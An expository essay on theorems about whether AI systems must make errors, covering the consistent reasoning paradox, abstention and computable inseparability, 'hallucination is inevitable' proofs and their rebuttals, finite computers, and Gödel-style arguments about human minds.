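### The consistent reasoning paradox

People usually give the same answer to a question when someone rephrases it. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system that tries to do the same and always answers must make mistakes, even on problems that a more limited system can solve perfectly.

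One of their examples is about chemotherapy. A patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in as little time as possible. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the best plan is to use only the second one, for two seconds. If both deliver 1/2 per second, any split that adds up to two seconds is equally good.

The difficulty comes from the many ways of describing a number. "One divided by two" describes 1/2, but so does any program that produces closer and closer approximations to it. To keep things simple, fix the first rate at 1/2 and let only the second vary. The five parts of the paradox then look roughly like this:

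1. *A specialised system that never errs exists.* Choose one wording for each value of the second rate. Only one of these wordings describes a tie, so a programmer can store its answer in advance. For every other wording, the system computes the second rate more and more precisely until it differs from 1/2, and then picks the faster treatment.
2. *A system that always answers every equivalent wording errs infinitely often.* There are now infinitely many wordings of the tie, too many to store. Somebody could also describe the second rate with a program that runs the system itself. The program produces approximations to 1/2 until the system has answered, and then shifts the rate very slightly up or down to make the answer wrong.
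3. *Detecting the errors is harder than solving the problems.* Suppose that a checker knows one correct answer, which is to use the second treatment for two seconds. To judge whether "one second of each" is also correct, it has to know whether the rates are exactly equal. Making the checker random doesn't solve this, because no random checker is right more than half the time on every question.
4. *Some correct answers have no correct logical explanation.* Suppose that the second rate departs from 1/2 only if an endless search eventually succeeds. If it never succeeds, "one second of each" is correct. But for some searches that never succeed, there is no proof that they never will.
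5. *A system that may say "I don't know" can be trustworthy.* It takes a time limit along with the question. If it finds a difference between the rates in time, it answers "I know" and gives the right plan with a proof. Otherwise it gives up. With enough time it can solve every problem except the tie.

The word "paradox" refers to the contrast between the first two parts. The problems are the same in both, but the second part includes more wordings of them.

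The time limit in the fifth part is essential. A system can discover that it can answer a question by answering it, but no program can sort all the wordings in advance into those that will eventually get an answer and those that never will. Bastounis and colleagues call this sorting an "I don't know" function, which a trustworthy system can compute only by trying to answer and giving up. Because their system is simple, it says "I don't know" to every wording of the tie, including "both rates are 1/2", which any patient could answer. A programmer could add such easy cases one by one, but could never add all the wordings of the tie.

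It is easy to read too much into the third and fourth parts. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a system with human-like intelligence "cannot be 'almost sure'" of its answers, but their theorem concerns a checker that must do better than chance on *every* question, including questions built to defeat it. Such a checker would be as good as a perfect one, because a programmer could run it through its possible random choices until more than half of them led to the same verdict. A checker could still be right on 95% of ordinary questions and fail on the ones built to defeat it.

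In the fourth part, an "explanation" is a mathematical proof that the answer is correct, which is much narrower than an account of facts, causes or reasons. If a programmer had stored the answer to the tie in a system, the system could faithfully explain that it gave the answer for that reason, even if nobody could prove the answer was right.

Bastounis and colleagues also tried such problems on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in 2024. Each chatbot got one example right and another wrong, and failed when asked to check a suggested answer. These results illustrate the paradox but are not evidence for it, since chatbots make arithmetic mistakes for many other reasons. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites the theorem to support its argument that developers should reward abstention. It does not apply the theorem directly to language models, because it doesn't claim that current models reason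 consistently in the required sense.

The paradox has received less academic scrutiny than the theorem about trust. In May 2025, the computer science database DBLP listed the paper by Bastounis and colleagues only as a preprint, and no journal version seems to have appeared since. There is therefore no public sign that it has passed peer review. This is a reason for caution about the finer claims, whose full proofs are in long supplementary material, but not a reason to think the theorem is false.

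### What abstaining costs

A system can always avoid errors by abstaining on everything, so the useful question is how many correct answers it can guarantee. In the note *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (April 2026), Imamura answers this question with a classical theorem about programs and claims no new mathematics.

A standard example shows how the theorem works. Take programs that print a 1 or a 0 and then stop, along with others that never stop. The question about each one is "Does this program print 1?" Suppose that a system never errs, always finishes, and answers the question correctly for every program that prints something. It may abstain on all the others. Now write a program D:

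1. Run the system on the question "Does D print 1?"
2. If the system answers "yes", print 0.
3. Otherwise, print 1.

If the system answers "yes", D prints 0, and if it answers "no", D prints 1, so either answer is wrong. If it abstains, D prints 1, so the system has failed to answer a question it was supposed to cover. The system fails in all three cases, so no such system can exist.

The programs that print 1 and those that print 0 are *computably inseparable*, meaning that no program that always finishes can separate all of the first from all of the second. Imamura's own example uses the statements that follow from the axioms of arithmetic and those that contradict them. A person with unlimited time could settle any of these statements by listing all possible proofs until she reached one that proved or refuted it. But a system that never errs and always finishes must leave infinitely many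 of them unanswered, since a programmer could fill a finite number of gaps with a list of answers.

A system can answer all these questions if it may run forever instead of abstaining. It runs the program, or searches for a proof, and reports what it finds. The user has to wait without knowing whether an answer will ever come. A time limit, like the one in the consistent reasoning paradox, ends the wait but loses the answers that would have taken longer. Imamura adds that even unlimited time wouldn't be enough for still harder classes of question.

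Some subjects have no such gaps. Known methods correctly answer every question in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and in elementary algebra with real numbers. The lender's formula is even simpler, and a short program could answer any question about how it scores an applicant. Imamura points out that a particular language model may not use a perfect method even when one exists.

### Which kinds of immunity the proofs exclude

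The theorems are easy to mistake for one general proof that AI systems must err. Their conclusions differ, and most of the work is in the conditions:

| Result | What no system can do | Sense of immunity excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | Answer every question about whether programs stop, without error | None of the four, since all of them leave room for abstaining |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | Be accurate and trusted, and solve everything that the people who trust it can prove | Full immunity that people also know about |
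| The same, in the simplest version | Be accurate, always finish, and solve everything that a patient person can | Full immunity, known or not |
| Bastounis and colleagues | Always answer every wording of certain problems, without error | None of the four, since the system may not abstain |
| Imamura | Never err, always finish, and answer every question in two inseparable groups | Full immunity for subjects that contain such groups |

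The proofs rule out full immunity only for subjects that include questions about arbitrary programs or something equally complex. None of them rules out abstaining immunity. They don't even rule out *known* abstaining immunity, since the time-limited system in the fifth part of the paradox comes with a proof that it never errs on its small subject. Nor do they set a minimum for how often a system will be wrong in ordinary use.

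### Questions that nobody asks

Patients and borrowers don't ask chatbots about programs that consult the chatbot and then do the opposite of what it says. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their results concern worst cases and that a limited system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They compare their results with Turing's, which also dealt with worst cases but still showed limits on what computers can do.

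The objection is even stronger against *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), which argues that every computable language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. Such proofs start from a numbered list of all possible language models and another of all possible questions. The correct answer to question 100 is then defined as something that none of the first 100 models outputs, and the other questions follow the same rule. Model 7 is therefore wrong about question 7 and every question after it, and every other model fails in the same way.

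In this argument, the supposed truth depends on the models' outputs, whereas a medicine's actual side effects do not depend on them. The formal setting also counts any reply outside a list of acceptable answers as a hallucination, which can include "I don't know." *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that abstaining shouldn't simply count as a wrong answer.

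Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that, for some sets of correct answers, any model will err on infinitely many inputs. But they prove that, with enough good training data, the *probability* of an error can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

These two claims are compatible because an infinite set of questions can be very unlikely to come up. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A system that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the rest makes infinitely many errors. Yet

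chance of an error = (1/2)²⁰ ≈ one in a million

The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorises its training examples and returns a blank for anything else. With enough examples, the training data will include nearly every question that users are likely to ask. This takes an impractical amount of data, since 26 letters and a space already allow more than 10²⁸ texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the method, and they expect a system to need far less data if it can rely on regularities in language. They use it to show that uncomputability alone can't explain why language models hallucinate in practice. If hallucinations are a practical problem, they argue, the cause must lie in the data or the training methods.

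That seems right for an invented court case or a wrong birthday. But their theorem assumes that every training answer is correct and that users' questions follow the same pattern as the training questions, so it doesn't guarantee that any real system will become reliable. It also wouldn't have helped the borrower, whose file was wrong.

Rare failures also matter more when somebody has a reason to look for them. Someone who writes a malicious program might be able to run a company's safety checker and make the program do harm only if the checker clears it. An accurate checker would abstain, and the company could refuse to install anything the checker doesn't clear, but it would then also turn away some harmless programs. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that programs that query an AI system about themselves may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general.

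### Finite computers

The halting problem allows unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. On a computer with limited memory, a program that runs for long enough must return to a state it has been in before. If nothing outside affects it, it will then repeat forever, so a checker could in principle settle every question by waiting for a repetition. This is hopeless in practice because a single kilobyte of memory can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different states.

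Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version of their theorem with a time limit of *T* steps. Their program runs A on the question of whether the program will stop within *T* steps. The program stops at once if A answers "no" and otherwise keeps running. If A answered "no" quickly, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong, so an accurate A can't answer "no" until almost all of the *T* steps have passed. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time, whether *T* is a thousand or a trillion.

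Limits on the length of questions are a more serious problem for the consistent reasoning paradox. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a system with human-like intelligence must accept questions of any length, because people can. Their example is finding the last digit of an enormously long string on a screen with a scrollbar. This argument is weak, because a person who drags the scrollbar to the end skips nearly all the digits, and a computer could do the same.

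Bastounis and colleagues' better reply is that the questions on which a system fails needn't be very long. For a system written in the programming language MATLAB, one of these questions is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the program. A computer with room for the system will therefore usually have room for the question. But a large language model contains many billions of numbers, far more than a chatbot accepts in one question. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the question only has to include the part of the system that handles basic arithmetic. That part might be short in an ordinary program, but it is hard to separate from the rest of a neural network.

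### Human limits

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved a related theorem, that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that such statements are true, so human minds surpass every machine and human thought can't consist of running a program. A central objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound, and without that premise they can't establish that the corresponding statement for that reasoning is true.

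Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from this argument. They compare a particular system with people who trust it, and accept that human reasoning is limited and often wrong.

A person can be put in the same position as A. Suppose someone asks Anna, "Will you answer this question with 'no'?" If she answers "no", she is wrong because she has just done so, and if she answers "yes", she is wrong because her answer wasn't "no". To avoid an error, she has to stay silent or say that she can't answer. Everyone else in the room can then correctly say that she didn't answer "no", because the question is about her answer and not theirs. If one of them were asked instead and avoided an error in the same way, Anna could correctly say that they didn't answer "no".
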